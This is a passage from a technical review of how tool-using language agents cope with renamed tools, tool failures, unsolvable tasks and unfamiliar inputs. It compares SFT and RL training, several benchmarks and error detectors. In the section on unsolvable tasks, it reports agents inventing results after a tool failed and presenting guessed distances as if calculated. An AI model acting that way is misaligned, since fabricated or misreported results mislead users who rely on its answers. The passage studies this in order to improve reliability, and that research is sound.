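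The starting score can be misleading early in training. After 200 steps, the SFT model solved 65.6% of unchanged tasks but 84.7% of tasks whose requests were padded with irrelevant text. The padding probably did not make the tasks easier, so relative losses at that stage are weak evidence of robustness or its absence.

Calls to the old tool are more direct evidence of memorised names. The SFT model makes them several times as often as the untuned model or the RL model. The untuned model may sometimes fail before it reaches the relevant step, but this doesn't explain the low rate for the RL model, which solves more tasks than the SFT model. SFT still raises the share of tasks solved with the misleading price tool, from 20.6% for the untuned model to 40.8%.

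Lv and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a live driving-distance service in place of their own distance tool, and retrained both models for it. The RL model was again less affected by changed names. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from the artificial data, but the live test used the same starting model and changed only one tool.

### Evidence from other models

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of actions with synonyms or meaningless symbols and kept the descriptions and tasks the same. They tested models including AgentLM-70B and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in 16 environments.

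Some of their models had similar scores before and after SFT, which largely avoids the problem of unequal starting points. The table gives success rates in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, untuned | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma3-4B, after SFT | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma3-12B, untuned | 22.5 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
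| Gemma3-12B, after SFT | 46.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, after SFT | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, untuned | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, after SFT | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |

SFT raises Qwen3-8B's score by 5 points with the original names but lowers it by 10.5 with synonyms and 14.5 with symbols. This is stronger evidence than OpenAgent's that SFT can make a model worse at using renamed tools, because the fine-tuned model scores below the untuned one. But the effect depends on the environment. In BabyAI, a simulation in which an agent moves through simple rooms, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scores 79.9 with the original names, 79.6 with synonyms and 84.2 with symbols, beating the untuned model in each case.

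Larger models are not reliably more robust. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, AgentLM-70B falls from 50.2 to 2.3 when synonyms replace the original names and to zero when symbols do, much like the 7B and 14B versions. Models without this kind of SFT are usually more stable. GPT-5-mini scores between 45.0 and 48.5 in the ALFWorld test in the table above, whatever the names. But its WebShop score falls from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols, so commercial models can fail too. The results from Gu and colleagues are therefore consistent with OpenAgent's on SFT, but their study did not compare SFT with RL.

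Tajdini and colleagues provide a partial check on RL. They trained two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-4B, with GRPO and then tested them with typing errors, distractor tools, and cheaper or faster alternatives to a familiar tool. In the last kind of test, the tool with the familiar name is the worse choice.

| Model | Original tasks | Average after changes | Loss in points | Relative loss |
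|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before GRPO | 63.7 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after GRPO | 73.3 | 40.6 | 32.7 | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before GRPO | 84.2 | 73.9 | 10.2 | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after GRPO | 84.8 | 76.4 | 8.4 | 10% |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widens in points but narrows slightly as a share of the starting score. Tajdini and colleagues emphasise the wider gap and attribute it to the worse tool now having the familiar name. On either measure, RL changes robustness only slightly. Both models solve more of the changed tasks after training than before. Each model was trained only once with each method, so small differences could be due to chance.

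Their results also show that RL leaves a model vulnerable to misleading names. When a request explicitly asks for a cheaper or faster tool, the RL-trained Qwen2.5-3B makes the right call 29.3% of the time. Neutral names such as `function_01` raise this to 46.0% with no further training. On ordinary tasks, neutral names lower the same model's score by only 2.6 points. A random name removes a clue but doesn't mislead the model as a familiar name on the wrong tool does. OpenAgent's RL model also handles random names well, but it handles changed documentation less well.

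A model can depend on tool names even without training on a particular set of tools. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), small spelling changes to the names reduced Llama3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing a tool from 58.1% to 37.1%, although the descriptions stayed the same. The effect varies between models. In a test with 15 tools in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), anonymous names lowered the score of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B from 100% to 80%, while Qwen 3 4B stayed at 100%.

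A model can also fail with random names because the descriptions are poor. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), replacing function names with names such as `func_1` reduced performance by about 3% on a collection of 1,200 functions with detailed descriptions. On two collections of more generic tools, whose descriptions were harder to interpret, performance fell almost to zero. OpenAgent has only twelve tools, each with a clear description of its inputs and outputs, so its random-name test is probably easier than the same test on a large, badly documented catalogue.

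## Failed calls, unexpected results and unsolvable tasks

A model can read a changed tool description before its first call, but it can detect a broken tool or an unusual result only after calling the tool. By then it already has a plan, and the unexpected result becomes part of the history that every later call depends on.

### How errors accumulate

In the simplest model of a long task, each of $n$ steps succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$, a ten-step task succeeds with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If a shift lowers $p$ by 5 percentage points to 0.90, the task's chance of success drops by 25 points to about 0.35.

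Real tasks break all three assumptions. A model that repairs half of its errors has an effective $p$ of 0.975 and completes 78% of ten-step tasks. Errors also cluster in certain tasks. If $p$ is 1 for half of the tasks and 0.9 for the rest, the average is still 0.95, but 67% of the tasks succeed. Finally, $p$ can change during a task. An unfamiliar error message can lower it even when the model has made no mistake. If such a message appears after the third step and lowers $p$ to 0.85 for the other seven, success falls to 27%.

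In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the length of a task. They turned written solutions to mathematics problems into Python functions and showed models only the functions' names, descriptions and inputs. With the right functions available, GPT-4o-mini solved 88% of problems with two dependent steps, 60% of those with six and 33% of those with seven. If the probability of success per step, $p$, were constant and fitted to the two-step problems, accuracy would be 68% and 64% on the longer ones. But longer problems are also harder without tools. The same model's accuracy then fell from 88% to 45% and 40%, so much of the decline has nothing to do with tool calls. The seven-step group also appears to contain only about 15 problems.

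Claude-4.6, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5 stayed accurate as the number of calls grew in a test that mixed five irrelevant functions with the right ones. GPT-5 called a tool for only 5% of the problems and Gemini for 19%, because both could usually do the mathematics directly. Claude called tools for 68% of the problems and solved 96.5% of those, so its results are better evidence than the other two models' that a recent model can chain calls correctly.

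### Unexpected results in OpenAgent

Lv and colleagues changed what tools return in OpenAgent, their artificial database of places. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Where a cell has three figures, the first is for when the distance tool is affected, the second for the coordinate tool and the third for the adult price tool. The second row appears to be a control in which a spare tool is available and nothing fails.

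| What the tool returns | Untuned model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal result | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Normal result, spare tool available | 22.5 / 25.8 / 25.0 | 81.1 / 82.2 / 82.2 | 88.9 / 90.1 / 88.5 |
| Same result in a new format | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Empty result | 20.6 / 20.7 / 18.1 | 57.7 / 62.2 / 45.8 | 69.2 / 68.3 / 50.0 |
| Error message | 20.7 / 25.3 / 20.7 | 58.8 / 61.5 / 45.7 | 72.7 / 76.1 / 54.3 |
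| Redirection to another tool | 23.5 / 22.7 / 23.2 | 58.1 / 65.1 / 48.9 | 88.9 / 90.0 / 88.5 |
| Correction of an argument | 30.5 / 29.1 / 28.9 | 58.2 / 58.6 / 56.0 | 68.5 / 91.4 / 91.4 |

The new format does no harm, but the published example changes little. It replaces a field labelled "location" with the words "location is" and leaves the coordinates unchanged.

When the distance tool fails, the SFT model solves 58% to 59% of the tasks, whether the tool returns nothing, an error, the name of a replacement or the correct argument. About 28% of OpenAgent's tasks involve distances. A model that failed all of those and did as well as before on the rest would score about 59%, so the messages probably hardly help the SFT model. In one run, the tool returned a message that it now required mode 3 instead of mode 2. The SFT model made up a meaning for the new mode and looked up an unrelated telephone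 number.

The RL model follows explicit instructions much better than the SFT model. Its score barely drops when it is told to use another tool, or to correct an argument for two of the three tools. With the third, the distance tool, it scores 68.5% even though it corrected the call immediately every time, which Lv and colleagues do not explain. When a tool returns an empty result, which gives no instruction, the RL model's score drops about as much as the SFT model's.

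The exploration scores, which should fall each time a model repeats a failing attempt, show the same pattern. After an error message, the RL model scores 0.15 to 0.52 and the SFT model scores 0.01 to 0.21. However, some of the SFT model's published scores for corrected arguments are exactly zero, which the formula $e^{-(n-1)}$ cannot produce. The researchers probably scored runs that never tried a working alternative as zero, so a low score may mean that the model continued with an invented result rather than that it kept repeating the call.

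### Difficulty and distribution shift

A low score after a failed call is not in itself evidence of distribution shift, because a timeout may be hard to handle even for a model that met thousands of timeouts in training. Let $A_{c,f}$ be the accuracy of a model that trained on clean runs and faces faults in the test, and define $A_{c,c}$ and $A_{f,f}$ in the same way. The total loss then has two parts:

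$$A_{c,c}-A_{c,f} = (A_{c,c}-A_{f,f}) + (A_{f,f}-A_{c,f}).$$

Faults in tool calls can lower a model's success rate both because they make tasks harder, even for a model trained on faults, and because the model did not see them in training. Suppose a model trained without timeouts solves 90% of clean tasks and 60% of tasks with timeouts, while a copy trained with timeouts solves 75% of the tasks with timeouts. The added difficulty then accounts for 15 points of the 30-point drop, and the distribution shift accounts for the other 15.

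OpenAgent's untuned model is a rough substitute for the missing comparison, because it never trained on OpenAgent's clean runs. Its score does not fall on average when an argument is corrected, and judging by its exploration scores of 0.65 to 1.00, it usually changed the call promptly. The SFT model loses 29% to 32% of its score in the same test. Following a correction is therefore not very difficult for a model of this kind, and SFT on clean runs seems to have weakened an ability the model already had.

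The pattern is less clear for empty results. Compared with the row in which a spare tool is available, scores fall by 9% to 28% for the untuned model, 24% to 44% for the SFT model and 22% to 44% for the RL model. All three may do worse because an empty result can also be a correct answer, such as when a place has no telephone number.

### Tasks that cannot be solved

OpenAgent also contains tasks where the right response is to say that no answer is available. In some, the researchers removed necessary information from the request. In others, a required tool returns a fatal error and has no substitute. A language model, Doubao, judged whether each response counted as a refusal.

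After a fatal error, the untuned model refused in 12.2% of cases and the SFT model in 0.2%. Lv and colleagues report that the RL model also refused too rarely, but failed differently. When the distance tool was unavailable, the SFT model claimed to have calculated the distance and gave 10,343.2 metres. In one run, the RL model wrote that the tool was unavailable, then assumed and submitted a distance of about 10,000 metres. In another run, it correctly refused.

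Missing information had similar effects. When asked for the district of an unnamed place, the SFT model made no call and answered "adname", the database's label for a district. The RL model searched for a place called "?", found nothing and answered "Unknown". But when a request for the distance between two places left out one latitude, the RL model copied the other place's latitude and reported the resulting distance as if it were correct.

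The reward gave the RL model no reason to refuse. Every training task had an answer, so a refusal could earn at most the 0.2 for correct format. A guess with probability $q$ of being right earned $0.8q + 0.2$ on average, which is never less than a refusal earned. The SFT model's training examples contained no refusals and no failed calls. The lack of failed calls may be why it does not mention the error.

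FAIL-TaLMs, a 2025 benchmark by Treviño, Contant and colleagues, also covers missing tools and underspecified requests, but on a much larger scale, with 1,749 examples and 906 tools. It can be used to test whether a model recognises these situations across many subjects, whereas OpenAgent can be used to compare two training methods on the same twelve tools.

Removing a tool does not always make a task unsolvable. When Choi and colleagues replaced all the right functions with five irrelevant ones, Claude-4.6 called tools for only 15% of the problems, down from 66%, and still solved 97.8% of all problems. Llama 3-8B called tools for 93% of the problems and solved fewer than 9% of those. Claude adapted its use of tools to what was available, but it could do the mathematics itself, which would not help with a request for a telephone number or a bank balance.

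### RobustBench-TC: 22 disturbances and 21 models

RobustBench-TC, the benchmark from Zhou and colleagues, is called *AgentRobustBench* in the latest version of the work (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), but its design is the same. It starts from 199 tasks in five existing benchmarks and applies its 22 types of disturbance wherever they fit, which adds 3,522 test cases.

In one of the bug reports behind these types, a user's typing error ended up in an invented tool name and crashed the software that passes on calls. In another, an agent could wait forever because the software had no default time limit. In a third, OpenAI's software for building agents froze when two servers offered tools with the same name.

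A language model wrote the rewordings, and a fixed set of rules produced most of the duplicate tools. Zhou and colleagues chose an older model, GPT-4o-mini, to insert typing errors because stronger models tended to correct them or refuse to insert them. A program rather than a language model scored the calls.

The six transition errors are a timeout, a rate limit, a failed authentication, a server error, malformed data, and a notice that a parameter is no longer valid. The score depends on the model's turn after the error, and a correct retry earns full credit.

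The table gives accuracy on clean tasks in percent and the loss in percentage points for each component. It leaves out two models trained with the researchers' own method and six other models of up to 14 billion parameters. LoopTool, MUA-RL and ToolRL are methods for training tool-using models with RL.

| Model | Clean | Observation | Action | Reward | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.9 | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
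| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.9 | 4.0 | 16.8 | 41.1 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 | 1.9 | 17.1 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.9 | 3.9 | 14.3 | 46.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 42.9 | 29.6 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| MUA-RL-8B | 67.8 | 2.3 | 15.6 | 40.1 | 22.9 |
| MUA-RL-14B | 62.8 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 33.4 | 20.2 |
| MUA-RL-32B | 68.3 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 39.7 | 21.8 |
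| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 60.8 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after RL (ToolRL) | 63.8 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after SFT | 59.8 | 1.9 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |

Observation perturbations lowered every model's score by less than 5 points. Misspellings hurt generative retrieval far more, perhaps because a tool-using model can compare the request with a short list of tools in its prompt. However, OpenAgent's padded requests lowered its RL model's score by 30 points, so the losses may be this small only when the rewording is light.

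Action perturbations, mostly duplicate tool names, usually lower the score by 10 to 20 points. Reward perturbations lower it by about 40 points on average. The typical error is choosing a wrong tool whose name suggests it is fast or cheap, even when its description lists a higher cost. The score falls most when the right tool's name is also abbreviated. One of the five source benchmarks counts towards the clean score but has no action or reward cases, so part of both drops may come from the difference in tasks.

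Transition errors lower scores by about 30 points on average, and the drop depends more on the model than on the type of error. The 3B ToolRL model failed 808 transition cases. It made a wrong call in 53% of them and no call in the other 47%, where it often told the user to try again later. Some of these responses may be reasonable. Reporting a failed authentication to the user can be better than retrying, and a model that drops a parameter after an error message marks it as invalid may lose credit if the scoring still requires the original arguments.

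The results for three versions of Qwen2.5-3B are consistent with OpenAgent's on SFT. All three versions solve about 60% of the clean tasks. After a transition error, the instruction-tuned version solves 37.1%, the RL version 32.3% and the SFT version only 2.1%. Unequal starting scores can't explain these differences, though the gap between the first two could be noise. The SFT model's drop in performance is only about one and a half times that of LoopTool-32B, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as roughly twice that of any RL-trained model.

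Larger models don't reliably do better under perturbation. LoopTool-32B solves more clean tasks than LoopTool-8B but slightly fewer under both reward and transition perturbations. We can't tell from these results whether perturbations hurt performance by making tasks harder or by differing from the training data, because none of the 21 models trained on the benchmark's runtime errors. The researchers' own training recipe also deliberately leaves these errors out.

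### Errors without an error message

RobustBench-TC reports every transition error explicitly, but a tool can also return a wrong value that looks normal, such as an old price from a cache. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compares these two kinds of failure on 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. The leaderboard's simulated environments include a file system, travel booking and share trading, and their contents change as the agent acts.

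In each trial, the software introduced at most one fault. A tool could time out, disappear, reject a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or return a wrong value of the usual type, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The first three are loud failures, which return an explicit error message, and the wrong value is a quiet one. Six models ran 1,920 trials, and Kraishan analysed the 1,694 in which no fault was planned or the planned fault occurred.

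| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Reached the same end state as a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents reported a problem in more than 91% of trials with a loud failure but in only 59% of trials with a quiet one. The 59% is probably an overestimate of how often they noticed the wrong value, since they also reported problems in 27% of trials in which the call had succeeded. If false alarms are equally common when the value is wrong, agents reacted to the wrong value itself in only about 44% of the trials that would not have had a false alarm.

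Two clean runs of the same task by the same model end in the same state 63.3% of the time. Compared with this baseline, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The reference solution used the missing tool, so some tasks may have had no other route to the same result. Kraishan writes that recovery was always possible, but also that retrying cannot undo the loss of a tool.

Timeouts do little harm in the Berkeley tasks, although transition errors lower models' scores by about 30 points in RobustBench-TC. One reason for the difference may be that an agent in the Berkeley tasks has up to 15 calls to recover, whereas RobustBench-TC scores a single turn. Wrong values also seem to do little harm, but the measure can miss harm because it compares only the final state of the environment. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user doesn't change that state, so it still counts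 as having recovered.

The six models form three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate thoughts before it acts, and an instruction-tuned model. The reasoning models reported problems 9.3 points less often than the instruction-tuned models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery did not differ significantly. Kraishan concludes that the reasoning models act more and notice less. But another language model judged whether an agent had noticed a problem from what the agent wrote after the result. An agent that recognised the problem in its hidden reasoning and changed course without mentioning it would therefore count as not having noticed. The difference between reasoning and instruction-tuned models is clearest for the Qwen3 pair and uncertain for the other two.

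Adding an instruction to check every result had no measurable effect on the Claude pair, the only pair that received it. In *Tools Fail* (2024), a short warning helped models detect silent errors, but those models only had to judge one output at a time. An agent in the middle of a task also has to remember what it expected and continue with its plan.

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) introduces ToolBench-X, which covers a wider range of faults. Tools in its multi-step tasks can have outdated specifications, reject calls, fail during execution, change their output or contradict another source. An agent can still solve every task by retrying, switching tools or cross-checking results, so refusing is never the right response. Agents that did well with reliable tools often failed when tools had these faults.

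More computation at test time brought only limited gains in ToolBench-X, while hints about the specific fault recovered many failed tasks. The agents must therefore have been able to make many of the repairs once they knew what was wrong. This fits the Berkeley results on wrong values, where a general instruction to check every result did little, perhaps because the agent still had to find the problem itself.

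### Older and newer models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small or older models. OpenAgent uses one seven-billion-parameter model from 2024. RobustBench-TC tests models with up to 32 billion parameters, plus o4-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. The Berkeley experiments use Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and Qwen3. FAIL-TaLMs dates from 2025. GPT-5, Claude-4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro appear only in the mathematics test, and their developers have all released stronger models since.

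The size of these losses probably doesn't carry over to current systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning reached the same end state in 84.4% of repeated clean runs, whereas both DeepSeek models and the Qwen3 reasoning model did so in 41.7%. Newer models may also have been trained on many more failed calls, so some of these inputs would no longer be unfamiliar to them. Silent errors are harder to cover in training, because a wrong balance or price can look exactly like a correct one, and an agent can recognise it only by comparing it with other information it has.

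## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A system that recognised unfamiliar requests could treat them differently before they caused an error. Detectors test whether an input is unlike the training data, whether a particular output is wrong, or whether the whole stream of inputs has drifted since training.

Detecting an unfamiliar input is different from predicting an error or detecting a shift in the distribution. A Dutch query is unfamiliar to an English retriever, but the retriever may still return the right page if the query is just a name. A routine request can lead to a wrong tool call. The distribution can also shift without any unusual inputs, for example when tax questions rise from 1% to 30% of queries in spring. Detectors that examine only inputs also miss concept shift, such as when a new article becomes the best answer to an old query, because the query itself hasn't changed.

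### A valid docid when no document fits

*WIDE* (2026) points out that a trie forces the model to output a specific identifier even when the query provides too little evidence for one. Generative retrieval therefore needs a check for unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a catalogue contains only "Leonardo da Vinci", "Leonardo DiCaprio" and "Mona Lisa", and someone asks how to repair a bicycle. The model gives the two permitted first words, "Leonardo" and "Mona", probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002. If the software rescales these to sum to one, they become 0.8 and 0.2, and the search looks confident. The original values suggest that the query doesn't fit the catalogue, since 99.9% of the probability went to words that the trie forbids. Fine-tuning probably weakens this signal, because a model trained only on valid docids learns to begin every output with a valid token.

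*WIDE*, a method for retrieval across different media, uses the entropy of the model's output distribution as a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_t P(t)\log P(t).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Where uncertainty is high, the method expands the set of candidates instead of guessing.

This improves the search, but it doesn't test whether entropy identifies unfamiliar queries. No published test appears to measure how well any detector separates familiar from unfamiliar queries for a generative retriever. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy under shift but didn't test detection. The energy score in MixLoRA-DSI flags unfamiliar documents, rather than queries, during an update, and plan overlap in PAG requires the original query, which a live system doesn't have. The closest evidence comes from summarisation and translation,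 where a model also generates a sequence from an input.

### Scores for a single input

The cheapest score is the probability of the output, which beam search already computes for every docid it returns. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities makes outputs of different lengths comparable:

$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log P(y_m \mid y_1,\dots,y_{m-1},q).$$

The exponential of this average is the perplexity, which is low when the model is confident.

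Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested perplexity as a detector. They fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news articles, then gave it articles from other publishers, Reddit stories, forum threads and chats. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity scored 0.424, so the model was usually more confident about the unfamiliar articles. A common failure was summarising a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

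Distance in embedding space avoids relying on the model's confidence. Ren and colleagues averaged the encoder's final vectors for an input into one vector $z$. They computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors over the training inputs, and measured the Mahalanobis distance (in its squared form):

$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

The covariance matters because training inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 100 and 1. An input 10 units from the mean in the first dimension has a distance of $10^2/100 = 1$, while an input 5 units from the mean in the second dimension has a distance of $5^2/1 = 25$. The second input is the unusual one, even though its Euclidean distance from the mean is smaller.

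Some inputs are far from the training data simply because they are unusual texts. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance to a broad background collection, in this case general web text:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}_{\text{train}}(z) - \text{MD}_{0}(z) = 2\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p_{\text{train}}(z)} + \text{constant}.$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_0$ are the normal distributions fitted to the training and background vectors. The relative distance is therefore a likelihood ratio, which is high when the input looks more like general text than like the training data.

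Two language models can provide such a ratio directly, as $\log P_{\text{base}}(x) - \log P_{\text{tuned}}(x)$, where the tuned model has had further training on familiar inputs. Suppose the base and tuned models give log-probabilities of −40 and −38 to a familiar kind of query that contains a rare chemical name. The rare name lowers both values, so the ratio is only −2. A query in unfamiliar slang with values of −30 and −45 has a ratio of 15. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object in *Trust the Typical* that running two models takes a lot of computation and that the method assumes the base model covers every kind of anomaly. A retriever trained only to write docids also gives no probability for the query itself, so an operator would need a separate model of query text.

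The table gives AUROC for the summarisation model. The last row is for a simple classifier that Ren and colleagues trained to distinguish the vectors of training inputs from those of background texts.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Distance, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
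| Relative distance, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Classifier, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Almost any distance score can distinguish a chat from a news article, but the methods differ more in how well they detect small shifts. On news, the output score performs best among the distance scores, perhaps because bad summaries look different from good ones. In generative retrieval, a wrong docid looks just like a right one, so distance between inputs is probably the better choice.

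In translation, relative distance scored 0.957 on passages from the Koran but 0.389 on legal texts. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set, and the model translated them well, so failing to flag them as a new source does no harm.

Later work has found weaknesses in these scores. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that averaging a text's token vectors can hide differences between texts. A text whose two tokens have values of −1 and 1 has the same average as a text whose two tokens are both 0, so the Mahalanobis distance can't separate them. Ganguly and colleagues report that pretrained models group texts into clean clusters by subject area, but fine-tuning breaks up these clusters, and unfamiliar inputs can fall into the gaps and go undetected. This is a reason to compute distances with a general-purpose encoder rather than the fine-tuned retriever.

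Ganguly and colleagues' own detector, T3, does this with three general-purpose encoders. It checks how a prompt's nearest neighbours relate to those of about 40,000 ordinary prompts and never trains on harmful ones. In a preliminary test on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.944 and ordinary distance 0.733. The full method wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts while catching 95% of the texts in OffensEval, a test set of offensive language. But the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant and the OffensEval texts are social media posts, so part of this success may come from recognising the type of text. A retriever's unfamiliar queries can resemble its familiar ones much more closely than these posts resemble instructions.

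### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Ren and colleagues also tested how well unfamiliarity predicts errors by asking people to rate the summaries. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the examples in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On BBC articles, the correlation with human ratings was 0.256 for perplexity and only 0.053 for the output's relative distance. Distance therefore barely predicts which familiar inputs the model will handle badly. On chats, perplexity's correlation fell to 0.068.

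On all the datasets combined, perplexity scored 0.300, distance 0.385, and the sum of their percentile ranks 0.415. Perplexity helps with ambiguous but familiar inputs, while distance helps with inputs unlike those the model was trained on. When the researchers discarded the summaries with the worst combined scores, they removed summaries of Reddit stories and chats first.

Beam search provides another signal with almost no extra computation. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) measures how much the other candidates in the beam differ from the chosen answer, giving more weight to the more probable ones. For a retriever, a beam full of pages about bicycles would suggest less uncertainty than one split between bicycles, painters and tax law. However, a broad query could also produce a varied beam. Nobody seems to have tested the measure on docids.

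*The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) argues that the size of a retriever's scores is a poor measure of confidence in its results, especially for queries that require reasoning. Older methods use the spread of the scores instead, on the assumption that a relevant document should score clearly higher than the rest.

### Detecting wrong tool calls from internal states

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) tested directly for wrong tool calls by training a small classifier to recognise them from the model's internal vectors. They took conversations from Glaive, a public dataset of tool calls, covering subjects such as loans, health calculations and carbon footprints. They removed the correct call, had the model write its own, and counted the new call as wrong if its function name or arguments differed from the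 original after normalisation.

The classifier uses the final layer's vectors at the start of the function name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. It requires no second run of the model, and the surrounding software can block or repair a suspicious call before it runs.

| Model | Share of calls that were wrong | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of calling everything correct | Wrong calls caught | Alarms that were right |
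|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 76% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 73% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 17% | 74% | 83% | 62% | 34% |

The fourth column, calculated from the published counts, shows that accuracy is misleading here. For Qwen-7B, a detector that never raised an alarm would be more accurate than the classifier. The scores may also be too high, because the counts for GPT-OSS and Llama cover all 2,411 examples, although 60% of them were meant for training.

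Two simpler methods run the model three times and check whether the calls agree. They caught about 79% of the wrong calls for GPT-OSS, 73% for Llama and 45% for Qwen, with almost no false alarms. Healy and colleagues claim higher recall than these methods for all three models, but they compare averages over correct and wrong calls. The classifier catches more of the wrong calls only for Qwen. This comparison is approximate, because the simpler methods' scores imply a different share of wrong calls for two of the models. The classifier's clear advantage is speed. Its training and test calls come from the same dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether it works with unfamiliar tools.

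### A critic tested on unfamiliar tools

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) did test this in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*. Their detector, the Latent Critic, is designed to flag wrong tools and arguments the user never provided. If someone asks for a flight to Sydney and the model invents a date, the critic should output "ungrounded: date". The critic is a LoRA adapter that processes the call alongside the unchanged model and then outputs its verdict.

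For training, a simulated user revealed information gradually, while a hidden list recorded which arguments the user had supplied so far. One test used new tools from the same source as the training tasks. The other used 200 scenarios from ToolAlpaca, a collection of real-world services in 50 categories. The table gives AUROC for detecting invented arguments.

| Model and detector | Same source | ToolAlpaca |
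|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Qwen3-4B: simple classifier on internal vectors | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Qwen3-4B: separate fine-tuned judge | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-4B: Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B: simple classifier | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B: separate judge | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B: Latent Critic | 0.926 | 0.649 |

Distribution shift can also make a detector less accurate. The critic transfers well with Qwen but loses most of its advantage over chance with Llama. The simple classifier performs poorly on ToolAlpaca with both models. Checking whether an argument's text occurs in the conversation requires no training and scores 0.731.

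Entropy fails because the model often invents a plausible value with high confidence. Methods that compare repeated answers also fail if the model invents the same date each time. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning between repeated answers, scored only 0.639 and 0.460 in the two tests. Repetition worked for Healy and colleagues but not here, perhaps because their requests normally contained the necessary values and their errors varied from run to run.

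Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then let the critic block calls while an agent worked. After a block, the agent received either a general error message or one naming the invented argument. Precision below is the share of executed arguments that were correct, and recall is the share of required arguments that the agent supplied in executed calls. All figures are percentages.

| Test and response | Precision | Recall | Tasks completed | Correct calls blocked |
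|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source: no critic | 49.7 | 54.8 | 16.4 | none |
| Same source: general message | 66.1 | 41.9 | 20.3 | 9.4 |
| Same source: specific message | 69.8 | 54.4 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ToolAlpaca: no critic | 52.5 | 26.6 | about 2 | none |
| ToolAlpaca: general message | 62.3 | 21.3 | about 2 | 15.9 |
| ToolAlpaca: specific message | 66.8 | 25.3 | about 2 | 13.2 |

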